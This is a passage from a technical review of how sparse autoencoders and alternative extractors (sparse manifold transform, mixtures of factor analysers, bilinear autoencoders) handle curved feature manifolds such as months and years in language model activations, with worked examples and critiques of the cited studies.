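If the twelve months are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 centred on zero, an SAE could represent them with four latents, whose directions are u, −u, v and −v, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. It needs both signs because latents can't be negative. Each month then activates one or two latents (1.67 on average), and their values add up to 1.24 on average. With twelve latents, one for each month, only one is active at a time and its value is 1. Both solutions reconstruct the months perfectly. The second has a lower sparsity penalty but uses eight more latents.

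In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small SAEs on points from a circle. The latents divided the circle into arcs, which they call tiling. In SAEs with more latents, each latent covered a shorter arc and the loss was slightly lower. The loss could keep falling until the SAE had dozens of latents.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

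Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. They model an activation as a sum of points from several manifolds and ask which latents reconstruct the contribution of one manifold.

| Outcome | Latents for the manifold | Latents active at any one point |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | No more than the ambient dimension | The same small group everywhere |
| Shattering | Many, depending on the manifold's size | One or a few, each covering its own region |
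| Dilution | Many, with several for each region | An overlapping subset that changes gradually |

An SAE captures a manifold with ambient dimension m to precision ε if some fixed group of at most m latents can reconstruct every point on it to within ε. The latents' values then change smoothly along the manifold and can serve as coordinates. In shattering, each latent responds to one part of the manifold, much as each place cell in an animal's hippocampus fires when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. Bhalla and colleagues use "tiling" for both shattering and dilution.

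They prove a theorem about when capture occurs. It has three conditions:

1. The SAE has m latents whose directions span exactly the subspace that contains the manifold.
2. The largest cosine similarity between any two directions in the whole SAE, ignoring signs, is below 1/(2m − 1).
3. The SAE rebuilds every point on the manifold with an error of at most λ.

The m latents then capture the manifold to within a constant multiple of λ. The second condition prevents other latents from replacing the group. It requires a similarity below 0.33 for a flat circle and below 0.09 for a curve that winds through six dimensions, like Claude's curve of character counts. An SAE with a separate latent for each month on a flat circle violates this condition, because the directions for March and April have a similarity of 0.87.

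The theorem assumes that a suitable group of latents exists, and doesn't show that training will produce one. It also replaces the SAE's encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, an algorithm that chooses directions one at a time and recalculates their weights after each choice. A real encoder computes all the weights in one step and may choose worse directions. The proof allows negative weights. Without them, a circle centred on zero needs at least three latents, although it spans only two dimensions.

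Bhalla and colleagues also claim an impossibility result for SAEs modelled on manifold-learning methods, but it doesn't apply to ordinary SAEs. In the SAEs they consider, each latent represents a landmark point instead of a direction. The latents' values must add up to one, so every reconstruction is a weighted average of the landmark points.

Suppose an activation is the sum of a vector for the month and a vector for the time of day, which lie on curves in perpendicular subspaces. The landmarks have to lie close to actual activations, so each represents a combination such as March at noon. If the time-of-day vector always has length 3 or more, and each landmark is within 0.1 of an actual activation, then every landmark is at least 2.9 away from the curve of months, so no subset of the landmarks traces the months alone. Ordinary SAEs avoid this problem because they add up their latents' contributions,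 so one can leave out those for the time of day.

### A test with known manifolds

To find out which outcome training produces, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from 48 manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. The manifolds were circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments, with six variants of each. They gave each manifold its own randomly oriented subspace and scaled them all to the same typical size. Each activation was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise. They then trained top-k SAEs with 512 latents and k between 3 and 25 on two million of these activations.

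They measured capture with a score called restricted R². For each manifold, they chose the latent whose direction explained the most variance in the manifold's contribution, removed what it explained, chose the next, and so on. They then rebuilt the contribution from the chosen latents alone, using the values that the SAE had given them:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (total squared variation of the contribution)

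A score near 1 from a group no larger than the manifold's ambient dimension indicates capture.

The score was highest when k, the number of active latents, was about 4. When k was lower, unrelated manifolds had to share latents. When k was higher, dilution occurred, meaning that several latents were redundant and each became less specific.

This peak probably marks the best partial capture among the SAEs tested, rather than full capture. The eight manifold types have ambient dimensions that add up to 21, so four random manifolds have about 10.5 dimensions in total on average. An SAE with only four active latents can't use a complete set of directions for each manifold.

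The test is also probably less crowded than a language model. The 48 manifolds have 126 dimensions in total, so in a 128-dimensional space each could in principle have its own subspace, perpendicular to the others.

### Llama's years and days

Bhalla and colleagues then used prompts such as "They are 40 years old" to collect activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B for nine concepts, including age, temperature, colour, days and years. PCA showed smooth shapes for these concepts with only a few components.

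They trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens of general text, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. The types were the standard SAE, top-k, BatchTopK (which lets the number of active latents vary between tokens), JumpReLU (which switches off any latent below a learned threshold) and Matryoshka (which trains nested groups of latents to work on their own). They analyzed SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations.

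The SAEs did not capture the manifolds compactly. As the researchers added latents to a manifold's group, the explained variance kept rising until the number of latents was well above the ambient dimension. They conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds across many latents.

Comparing the size of the groups with the ambient dimension is a little unfair, because a compact solution with non-negative latents may need two latents per dimension. The circle, for example, uses four latents in two dimensions, with directions u, −u, v and −v. How far the groups exceed twice the ambient dimension matters more than whether they exceed the dimension itself.

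A tuning curve plots a latent's value against the value of the concept. The ten most important latents for years had smooth, overlapping tuning curves, limited to certain years. In most SAEs, some latents responded to the last digit and became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. A digit and a decade together identify a year, but a latent for years ending in 7 covers separate points on the manifold instead of one continuous stretch.

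Llama's tokenizer splits 1987 into "198" and "7", and the researchers used the activation of the last token. Some of the digit latents may therefore be detecting the token "7" more than a position in time.

For the days of the week, the researchers sampled points throughout the space of the top three principal components and recorded which latent was most active at each. Each day had its own region. Top-k SAEs divided the space by angle, while standard SAEs divided it with flat boundaries.

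Bhalla and colleagues think this division into local detectors helps explain why automated descriptions of single latents are often poor and why SAEs trained with different seeds learn different latents.

### Grouping latents that are active together

If an SAE has spread a manifold over many latents, one has to work out which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues do this with an Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets. They reduce each latent i to s_i = 1 if it is active and −1 if it isn't, and model the probability of a whole pattern of active and inactive latents as

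p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

where the first sum runs over all pairs. The number h_i accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling J_ij is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other.

With only two latents, one can calculate the coupling directly:

J = ¼ ln[ P(both) · P(neither) / (P(only the first) · P(only the second)) ]

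Suppose two latents are each active in 1% of texts. If they are independent, both are active in one text in 10,000, and their coupling J is zero. If both are active in 0.5% of texts, J is 1.32. If both are active in only one text in 100,000, J is −0.58. Detecting a negative coupling between rare latents takes a lot of text, because even independent ones would seldom be active together.

With more than two latents, J_ij is zero exactly when i and j are independent given the states of all the others. So if two latents are correlated only because both occur with a third, the coupling between them is zero.

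Capture should produce mostly positive couplings within a group, because the group's latents are all active together. Shattering should produce mostly negative ones, because a text about March isn't usually also about July. Dilution gives a mixture. The researchers therefore search for groups with strong couplings of either sign, and keep the groups whose activity PCA can describe with a few components.

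In the artificial data, the groups matched the true manifolds most clearly when k was between about 8 and 16. This range contains the 10.5 dimensions that four manifolds have on average.

### Why similar directions were a poor guide

Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping latents with similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this can fail in either of the simpler cases, because latents that capture a subspace can be nearly perpendicular to one another, and latents that cover distant parts of a curve can point in very different directions. On a flat circle of months, for example, the directions for January and July are opposites.

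They compared five measures of how closely two latents are related, using the top three latents for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature). A good measure should give high values for two latents from the same concept and low values for two from different concepts. The Ising couplings and the probability that one latent is active given that the other is both did this well. Cosine similarity between the latents' directions and the correlation between their values both failed.

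The test is small, with only 36 pairs among nine latents, and it may have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. If the researchers chose the top three latents with the same procedure as for restricted R², each choice favoured directions that differed from those already chosen, because these added something new. Engels and colleagues did find the days, months and years with cosine similarity. Since a simple conditional probability worked about as well as the Ising model, the comparison gives little reason to prefer the more complicated method.

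A stronger result came from running the whole procedure without labels on one of the Llama SAEs. This produced separate groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as a group that nobody had specified in advance, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Projecting the original activations onto the subspace spanned by a group's directions showed the group's shape more faithfully than rebuilding activations from the latents or plotting the latents' values.

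Even so, Bhalla and colleagues describe this kind of recovery as "possible but unreliable". Many latents respond to more than one concept, which adds links between unrelated groups. Under dilution, which they think is the state of current SAEs, the mixed couplings may not form clear groups at all. They regard grouping latents afterwards as a workaround until better extractors exist.

### Spending latents on common manifolds

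Tiling could also make larger SAEs less useful. An SAE has a limited number of latents, and those that divide a familiar curve more finely aren't available for features it has yet to find. Michaud and colleagues study this as a problem of allocation. If feature i occurs with probability p_i, and n_i latents leave a loss of L_i(n_i) when it occurs, the SAE should minimise

Σ p_i L_i(n_i), subject to Σ n_i = N

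where N is the total number of latents. This assumes that each latent serves a single feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces, neither of which is quite true of real SAEs.

If every feature is simply present or absent, each needs only one latent, and an SAE with N latents learns the N most common features. But the loss on a manifold can keep falling as the SAE uses more latents for it. Suppose that a manifold occurs in a tenth of all texts and that its loss with n latents is n^−0.05. The hundredth latent still reduces the average loss by about 0.1 × 0.05 × 100^−1.05, or 0.00004. A latent for a new feature that occurs in one text in 100,000 reduces it by at most 0.00001. The SAE would use about 370 latents for the manifold before a latent for the rare feature reduced the loss more.

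For the general case, they assume that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α) and that the loss on every feature falls as n^−β. In the best allocation, one more latent is worth the same amount on every feature, so p_i · n_i^−(1+β) must be equal for all of them. This gives

n_i ∝ i^−γ, with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

If β is greater than α, γ is below 1 and the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is less than α, γ is above 1. Common features then take up a fixed share of the latents however large the SAE becomes, and the number of features found grows only as N to the power (1 + β)/(1 + α). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, that power is 0.7, so an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only five times as many features.

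A single manifold can be enough to cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which the most common feature was a manifold, every other feature was either present or absent, and β was far below α. With 100 million latents, the simulated SAE found 3 million features, and the other 97 million or so latents went to the manifold.

### Do real SAEs do this?

Michaud and colleagues leave this question open because they don't know α or β for a real network. To estimate β, they trained SAEs on points from hollow spheres of various dimensions. For spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents.

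When the points also varied in distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension. The SAEs had apparently learned a direction and its opposite for each axis. Real features usually vary in strength, which is why the circles Engels and colleagues found were closer to cones. Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument that manifolds don't harm SAE scaling.

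A standard encoder uses a fixed threshold, which probably explains the difference, because no single threshold isolates March at every radius. At radius 1, a threshold between 0.87 and 1 works. At radius 2, February's projection onto March's direction is 1.73, which passes that threshold, and at radius 0.5, March's own projection is 0.5, which falls below it.

Michaud and colleagues tested standard and JumpReLU SAEs, which both use thresholds. A top-k SAE instead keeps only its highest-ranking latents, and making an activation longer doesn't change whether the latent for March ranks above the one for February. Top-k SAEs may therefore still tile manifolds whose activations vary in length, which would fit the division by angle that Bhalla and colleagues saw in Llama.

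Estimates of α are even less certain. In two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, the frequency of the latents scaled as their rank to the power −0.57 in one and −0.74 in the other. Michaud and colleagues take this to suggest an α of 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is −(1 + α), so these values would make α negative, which their model doesn't allow. They also caution that tiling would distort the frequencies.

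If an SAE tiles a low-dimensional curve heavily, many of its latents should have almost identical directions. For example, 1,000 latents evenly spaced on a flat circle would each have a cosine similarity above 0.9999 with their neighbours. In the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had a very close neighbour. Some of these SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. Researchers examined these latents in one SAE and found that the nearest neighbour of each was never active in 250 million tokens.

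In an SAE for the image classifier InceptionV1, a substantial fraction of the 7,680 latents had very close neighbours, but some of these may be duplicates. This is fairly good evidence against extreme tiling of simple curves in Gemma, but it is compatible with the milder dilution in Llama, where a manifold might use dozens of latents instead of thousands.

### The case for one-dimensional features

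Peng and colleagues think there are true one-dimensional features, which they call atomic, and that large enough SAEs recover them. They accept that activations form loops and other curved shapes, but argue that this doesn't refute their theory, because if the strengths of the atomic features contain all the information in an activation, any curved shape should appear in those strengths too.

They checked this with their largest SAE (131,072 latents) for one of Google's Gemini embedding models. They gave the model the 366 dates from "January 1" to "December 31" and picked twelve latents related to months. PCA on these latents' values recovered a curved arrangement of the dates like the one in the full 3,072-dimensional embeddings. They did the same for 374 hex codes for strong colours, using eight latents. PCA used only the latents' values, so similar directions can't have produced the shapes.

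This shows that a few one-dimensional latents can carry the shape of a manifold, but tiling predicts this too. If each of the twelve latents were equally active throughout its own month and inactive otherwise, the months would be twelve equally distant points with no order. The latents can place the months in calendar order only if they overlap or vary within the month. For example, the March latent might be weakly active in late February. Such latents are the overlapping local detectors that Bhalla and colleagues describe. Peng and colleagues also selected suitable latents and filtered the colours for suitable ones, so their result shows only that some sets of latents carry a manifold's shape.

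Their theory instead attributes similar directions to mixed features. In a small SAE, features that often occur together may share a latent, a mixture they call a molecule. For example, separate latents for words that start with "ab" and "ap" may each include part of a more general direction for words that start with "a". A larger SAE that allows enough active latents can separate the parts. Among 22 latents for words that start with "a" and various second letters, the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 latents to 0.008 in the one with 131,072.

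Peng and colleagues therefore recommend larger SAEs with more active latents, but in Bhalla and colleagues' artificial data, more active latents led to dilution. The two results don't directly conflict, because Peng and colleagues also increased the total number of latents, and word beginnings are separate categories with no obvious curve between them.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

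Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a feature. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that a one-dimensional feature is a line through zero and a k-dimensional feature is a k-dimensional subspace, so a claim about linear representation has to specify which kind of feature it refers to. Rotating the axes within the months' plane gives different lines but the same plane. Evidence supports atomic features only if it favours particular lines within the plane.

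Much of the usual evidence for separate linear features could also come from a curve. Barez and colleagues, for example, cite accurate linear probes and successful steering along single directions in support of a weak linear hypothesis. If the months lie on a circle, a linear probe can still isolate March, and pushing an activation towards March moves it closer to March whether or not the network has a separate March feature.

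Counting dimensions would be more informative. The atomic theory requires that the strengths of features can always be recovered from the activations. This is possible only if any 2K of the atomic directions are linearly independent, where K is the largest number of features active at once. In an SAE with 128 active latents, any 256 directions would have to be independent, so twelve atomic month features would have to span twelve dimensions. If the months' activations occupy only five dimensions, at most five of the twelve directions can be independent, and the latents can't all be atomic.

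By this test, Claude's representation of character counts looks more like tiling, because ten features describe a curve with 95% of its variance in six dimensions. The ten directions could still be independent if some of the dimensions they span contain only the remaining 5%. Peng and colleagues also tested only embedding models and left the residual stream to future work.

Another test would be to track one continuous concept, such as hue or the date, across increasingly large SAEs with enough active latents. If the concept has atomic features, the number of latents for it should eventually stop growing, and their directions should stay distinct. If the SAEs are tiling a curve, the number should keep growing, and the directions should get closer together. The number could also settle at about two per dimension, as it did for Michaud and colleagues' spheres of varying radius. In that case,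 the SAE would have found the right subspace, but its axes within that subspace could be arbitrary.

Peng and colleagues' proof that atomic features are unique assumes that every combination of K features occurs, with strengths that vary freely. When a text mentions a single date, the strengths of latents that tile a curve don't vary freely, because moving from March towards April lowers the March latent's strength and raises the April latent's in a fixed relationship. One could also look for texts that break this relationship, such as ones that mention both March and July, and check whether the network uses the two strengths as separate quantities or only as positions on the same curve.

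## Feature extractors built from local or curved pieces

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) accept new activations but don't directly give a position along a curve, while Isomap and t-SNE give positions only for the points they were fitted on. An extractor for curved features should accept a new activation, return its coordinates and rebuild the activation from them. Comparing the rebuilt activation with the original shows how much the coordinates leave out. Rebuilding also makes editing possible, because to change March to April inside a network, a researcher has to turn the new coordinate back into an activation.

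For a flat circle with a known centre, the earlier formulas for the months are enough. For a curve of unknown shape, one can adapt locally linear embedding, as Chen, Paiton and Olshausen (2018), in *The Sparse Manifold Transform*, explain. One finds the weights that best rebuild the new activation from its nearest neighbours, then applies the same weights to the neighbours' coordinates:

y = Yα

where α lists the weights and each column of Y holds the coordinates of one original point. For an activation halfway between March and April, both weights are ½, and the coordinates are the average of the two months' coordinates, which lies at 75 degrees. Applying the weights to the original activations rebuilds the new one. The drawback is that one has to store the whole dataset and search it for neighbours every time.

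### The sparse manifold transform

Chen and colleagues replace the dataset with a learned dictionary. They start with sparse coding, a forerunner of the SAE, which approximates an input x by Φα. The columns of Φ are learned directions, and α contains mostly zeros. They treat the directions as landmarks along a manifold, much like SAE latents that tile a curve. A second matrix P gives each landmark a position, and the input's coordinates are

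β = Pα

They worked with video, where consecutive frames are natural neighbours, so they didn't need to search for any. They chose P so that each frame's coordinates lie about halfway between those of the frames before and after it:

Pα_t ≈ ½Pα_{t−1} + ½Pα_{t+1}

Setting P to zero would satisfy this perfectly, so the coordinates must also be uncorrelated and have a fixed variance. To get back to an image, one searches for a sparse, non-negative α that makes Pα close to β, then computes Φα.

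A patch of an image often contains several moving edges, so it corresponds to several points on the manifold. Chen and colleagues therefore keep more coordinates than a single point would need. For example, if a text activates March and July at half strength each, the sum in the coordinates (cos t, sin t), where t is the month's angle on a circle, is the same as for May at half strength. Adding the coordinates (cos 2t, sin 2t) distinguishes the two cases, because they have opposite values there. In a demonstration with 300 landmarks on a flat disc, 21 coordinates were enough to recover four points at once, apart from small shifts.

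The experiment on 20 by 20 pixel patches from natural videos used 4,000 landmarks and 200 coordinates. The sparse code α changed abruptly from frame to frame while β changed smoothly, and the method could still rebuild a good approximation of the video. Landmarks with similar positions had similar lengths and orientations, so P had in effect sorted the dictionary.

Text has no equally convenient sequence, because the month a text refers to doesn't change smoothly from one token to the next. A researcher could write sentences that step through the calendar, but would then have to choose the concept in advance.

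### Mixtures of factor analysers

A mixture of factor analysers (MFA), which Zoubin Ghahramani and Geoffrey Hinton described in 1996, covers the data with many flat, slightly blurred patches. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied it to language models. Each patch, or region, has a centre μ_k and a matrix W_k whose R columns span a local subspace. According to the model, an activation in region k is

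h = μ_k + W_k z + ε

where z holds R independent coordinates with a variance of one, and ε is noise whose variances form a diagonal matrix Ψ. If a fraction π_k of activations come from region k, the density of activations is

p(h) = Σ π_k N(h; μ_k, W_kW_kᵀ + Ψ)

where N is the normal density with the given mean and covariance. Training adjusts the centres, subspaces, noise and fractions to make the observed activations as probable as possible. It uses no labels.

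The fitted model handles a new activation in three steps:

1. Compute the probability that the activation came from each region, g_k = π_k N_k / Σ π_j N_j, where N_k is the density of region k at h.
2. Compute its coordinates within each region, z_k = (I + W_kᵀΨ⁻¹W_k)⁻¹ W_kᵀΨ⁻¹(h − μ_k). This is roughly a projection onto the region's subspace, pulled slightly towards the centre to allow for noise.
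3. Rebuild the activation as Σ g_k (μ_k + W_k z_k).

Usually one region gets nearly all the probability, so the result is a centre plus an offset within one subspace. As with the plane of months, the method identifies a subspace but not its axes, because rotating the columns of W_k leaves W_kW_kᵀ unchanged.

### Two flat pieces on an arc

Suppose activations are spread evenly along an arc of a circle of radius 1, from January (0 degrees) to May (120 degrees). One region covers January to March and another covers March to May. Each region has a single coordinate, so it is a straight line with some noise around it.

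The centre of the first region is the average of its points, which lies 0.955 from the centre of the circle in February's direction. The line passes through this point at right angles to that direction. February is 0.045 outside the line. The line crosses the arc about 17 degrees on either side of February, and by March it is 0.089 outside the arc.

The two regions meet at March. Each line misses it by 0.089 in a different direction, and the two reconstructions are also 0.089 apart, so if an extractor picked a single region for each point, its reconstruction would jump by that amount at the join. An MFA gives the two regions equal probabilities at March and averages their reconstructions, which reduces the error to 0.077. If the noise matches the arc's spread around each line, the probabilities change quickly near the join, and the first region's is still above 0.99 five degrees before March.

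Using four pieces of 30 degrees each reduces a single piece's error at a join from 0.089 to 0.023, because halving the length of a piece cuts the error to about a quarter.

The coordinates are a bigger problem than the error. Each region has its own coordinate, which measures position along its line. The first region's runs from −0.5 in January to 0.5 in March, and the second region's starts again at −0.5. Either axis could also point the other way. To get one coordinate for the whole arc, a researcher has to work out which regions are neighbours and line up their axes.

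### Regions in Gemma and Llama

Shafran and colleagues trained twelve MFAs on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each MFA had about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten coordinates per region. They trained each one on 100 million activations from general text.

Some regions were narrow and covered a single word, such as "National", with coordinates that separated sports leagues from government committees. Others were broad, such as one that covered film and television genres, with coordinates for fantasy, sitcoms and spy stories. Narrow regions became more common as the number of regions grew, although Llama's regions stayed mostly broad.

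A concept often spans several regions. For example, separate regions for happiness, surprise and other feelings were neighbours and together covered emotions. The researchers took 670 regions and asked a language model whether each one's three nearest neighbours shared its theme. At least one did in 61% of cases, and all three did in 20%. This shows that nearby regions are often related, but not that they form a smooth surface.

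### Isolating a quantity the model uses

They also tested whether an MFA can isolate quantities that affect a model's answers, using the public benchmark MIB. The quantity is an entity's continent, country or language in the RAVEL tasks, and the position of the right answer to a multiple-choice question in the MCQA task. For each task, they changed the part of the activation that supposedly holds the quantity and measured how often the model responded as it should.

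The benchmark includes two supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) learns which coordinates to change, and distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a whole subspace. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Quantity | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
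| Gemma | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma | Answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama | Answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The MFA beat the SAE in all eight comparisons, beat DBM in five, and beat DAS in two. PCA did better than the MFA on Llama's answer position.

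These scores make the MFA look somewhat better than it is. The researchers used labelled examples to choose which regions and coordinates to change, as the benchmark also does for SAEs, so only the fitting was unsupervised. They also trained small MFAs on the benchmark's own training prompts and reported the best combination of settings. If they chose it using the same validation data, the reported scores are slightly too high.

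It is also unclear how much dividing the space into regions helped. A single factor analyser, which has only one region, matched the mixture on RAVEL. On answer position, it reached only about 35% for both models, while the mixtures reached 80.2% and 70.5%. The researchers take this as evidence that local structure matters for answer position. But PCA also uses one set of directions everywhere, and it scored 77.9% and 74.3%. The single analyser may have done poorly because it had at most 50 dimensions rather than because it had one region.

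The within-region coordinates mattered for answer position. When the researchers changed only the choice of centre, Gemma's score on answer position fell from 80% to 39%, though its RAVEL scores hardly changed. In separate steering tests, moving activations towards a region's centre usually worked better than adding an SAE direction, but prompting the model worked better than either.

### Latents that are quadratic in the activation

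An ordinary SAE latent becomes active on one side of a flat boundary. A bilinear autoencoder instead multiplies two projections of the activation,

z = (a·h)(b·h)

where a and b are learned vectors. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, used such latents to look for curved features, and Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, developed the method further.

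If a and b are the same vector, the latent is a squared projection. Adding two of these describes a circle. For the months, with the mean subtracted,

(u·h)² + (v·h)² = r²cos²θ + r²sin²θ = r²

The points in the plane of u and v that give this value form the circle of radius r. Sums of more squares describe spheres and ellipsoids, and subtracting squares gives hyperboloids. Any combination of quadratic latents is also quadratic and can be written as hᵀMh for some symmetric matrix M. The eigenvectors of M show which directions the latent depends on, so one can find the plane of the months from the trained weights alone.

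The latent's value is r² for all twelve months, so one still has to calculate the angle to find the month. Subtracting the squares gives r²cos 2θ, which varies but is the same for January and July, because h and −h always give the same value. A latent can still distinguish the two months if the activations have a constant part along some other direction m, because (m·h)(u·h) then has opposite signs for January and July.

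The decoder has the same blind spot. It rebuilds hhᵀ, the table of products of every pair of coordinates, which has about a million entries for a layer of 1,024 dimensions. The latents are linear functions of this table, and so is the reconstruction. The researchers avoid ever writing the table out by computing the squared error as

zᵀKz − 2‖z‖² + ‖h‖⁴

where K holds the similarities between the latents. But hhᵀ determines h only up to its sign, and the rebuilt table usually isn't the product of any single vector with itself. Turning it back into an activation takes an extra approximation and a choice of sign.

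To make each latent selective, they add a penalty on its density across a batch of n tokens:

(‖z‖₁/‖z‖₂ − 1) / (√n − 1)

Here z lists one latent's values on all the tokens. The density is 0 if the latent is active on a single token and 1 if it is equally active on all of them. A latent that is equally active on 100 tokens out of 10,000 has a density of 9/99, or 0.09. Doubling all the values doesn't change the density, so training can't lower the penalty by shrinking them all equally.

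Dooms and colleagues also argue that squaring makes latents naturally selective. For random unit vectors in 1,024 dimensions, (w·h)² exceeds ½ about 10⁻⁵⁶ times as often as w·h does. This comparison is uneven because (w·h)² exceeds ½ only when |w·h| exceeds about 0.71, whereas the unsquared latent only needs w·h to exceed 0.5. If both had the same cutoff for w·h in absolute value, the squared latent would be active twice as often, since it also responds to the opposite direction.

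### Grouping the quadratic pieces

In the 2025 version, the autoencoder passed 16,384 latents through a bottleneck of 2,048 mixtures. Dooms and Gauderis looked for groups of latents that the bottleneck mixed together, combined the ten strongest in each group and took the three most important eigenvectors of the result. They plotted activations from layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, in those three dimensions.

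In one plot the first digits of years formed an off-centre circle, and in another the uses of "new" formed a triangle. The researchers inspected about 50 candidates and saw some non-linear structure in roughly half, but picked the published examples by hand.

The 2026 version learns the groups during training. Dooms and colleagues compared three designs with 8,192 latents each. An atomic latent uses one pair of projections. A composite latent can mix many pairs, but training keeps only 0.1% of the possible mixing weights, or about 16 per latent on average. A fully quadratic latent has no such limit.

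A latent's rank is the number of independent directions it depends on, which is two for a circle and three for a sphere. At layer 18 of Qwen3.5-0.8B, five directions captured most of the strength of most composite latents. Many needed only one, and a long tail needed more. Most fully quadratic latents depended on nearly every direction available. Low-dimensional groups therefore appear only when the design encourages them, so the composite result is weaker evidence about Qwen than it first seems.

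A rank above one doesn't imply a curve either. Dooms and colleagues describe four common shapes in the plots:

| Shape | What the activations do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cone | Extend along a line or cone | Specific years; the token "c" |
| Cluster | Form separate groups in a shared subspace | References to the USA, with a group for each token of "U.S." |
| Interpolation | Run smoothly between other concepts | "Drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol |
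| Subset | Give positive values for one use and negative for another | "In" before a time and "in" before a place |

Only interpolation resembles the curve of months. Several unrelated directions can also share one latent, and the researchers often saw this with cones. Of the six latents they showed, which were not hand-picked, two were mainly linear and four looked more like clusters. The plots are better evidence for multidimensional features than for curved ones.

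### Comparing the extractors

| Extractor | Assumption | From coordinates back to an activation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | An activation is a sum of a few directions | Add up the latents' directions | Grouping latents afterwards |
| Sparse manifold transform | Landmarks lie on a manifold, and inputs change smoothly over time | Solve a sparse optimisation problem | An optimisation for every input |
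| Mixture of factor analysers | Activations lie near flat patches | Add the offset to the centre | A full subspace for every region |
| Bilinear autoencoder | A few quadratic patterns explain the products of coordinates | Approximate, and only up to sign | Computation that grows with the square of the number of latents |

None of these methods needs labels for fitting, although the sparse manifold transform needs ordered inputs.

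Shafran and colleagues state that SAEs reconstructed activations better than MFAs in every setting, but their figures include exceptions. The largest MFA had a lower mean squared error than the SAE at layer 8 of Llama (0.004 against 0.023) and a slightly lower one at layer 18 of Gemma. At layer 22 of Llama, the SAE had the lower error (0.038 against 0.045). Replacing each activation with its nearest cluster centre, using as many centres as the MFA had components, gave errors 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as the MFA's, so the local subspaces do improve reconstruction.

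Dooms and colleagues report that bilinear autoencoders reconstruct hhᵀ better than a top-k SAE in most layers. However, the SAE was trained to reconstruct the activation h itself and could use only 32 latents per token, while a bilinear autoencoder can use all its latents at once. The result doesn't show that bilinear autoencoders would reconstruct activations better. Among the bilinear designs, fully quadratic latents had the lowest error and atomic ones the highest.

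An MFA's features are probably the easiest to name, because one can read texts near a region's centre and at either end of a coordinate. Shafran and colleagues broke down 50 activations with each method and measured the share of the parts, weighted by length, that made sense in context. It was 0.96 for MFAs and 0.29 for SAEs. However, an MFA produces only two parts, a centre and an offset, and the raters judged offsets by whether similar activations shared a theme. For SAEs, they relied on public descriptions of single latents, and these descriptions are often poor. Bilinear latents take more work to name, because someone has to interpret a three-dimensional plot for each one.

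Bilinear autoencoders take little computation to train at a small scale. Training one on about eight million tokens took 15 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, but doubling the number of latents roughly quadruples the computation. MFAs need more storage than SAEs. An MFA with 32,000 regions of ten coordinates each has about 1.4 billion numbers in its centres and subspaces when built for Llama's 4,096-dimensional activations, compared with about 270 million for an SAE with 32,768 latents.

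### Why each extractor limits its flexibility

A more flexible extractor would fit the activations better, but it could do so without finding any structure in them. For example, an encoder could give every training text a random serial number, and a decoder could look up the activation for each number. This would reconstruct the training activations perfectly from a single meaningless coordinate. Causal tests don't automatically catch this, because an unrestricted non-linear map can also make almost any account of a network appear to fit.

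The sparse manifold transform restricts its coordinates to linear functions of the sparse code. A mixture of factor analysers (MFA) allows only flat pieces with a few dimensions, and a bilinear autoencoder allows only products of two projections. Each restriction makes the result easier to analyse, and the method's failures can show up as a large reconstruction error.

The restrictions also limit what the methods can capture. A quadratic latent can find the subspace of a curve that winds through six dimensions, but its value describes an ellipsoid or a similar surface there, not the curve. An MFA divides the space of whole activations into regions, so it can need many regions when features combine freely. If following the curves for month and hour of the day takes a separate region for each of the 12 months and 24 hours, the MFA needs 288 regions to cover every combination, whereas an SAE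 could use 36 latents. The ten coordinates within a region can capture some of this variation, but the MFA has to learn it separately for each region. When a text combines features in a way that was rare in the training data, the MFA still assigns its activation to the most probable region, even if no region fits well.

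## Testing whether a network uses the manifold

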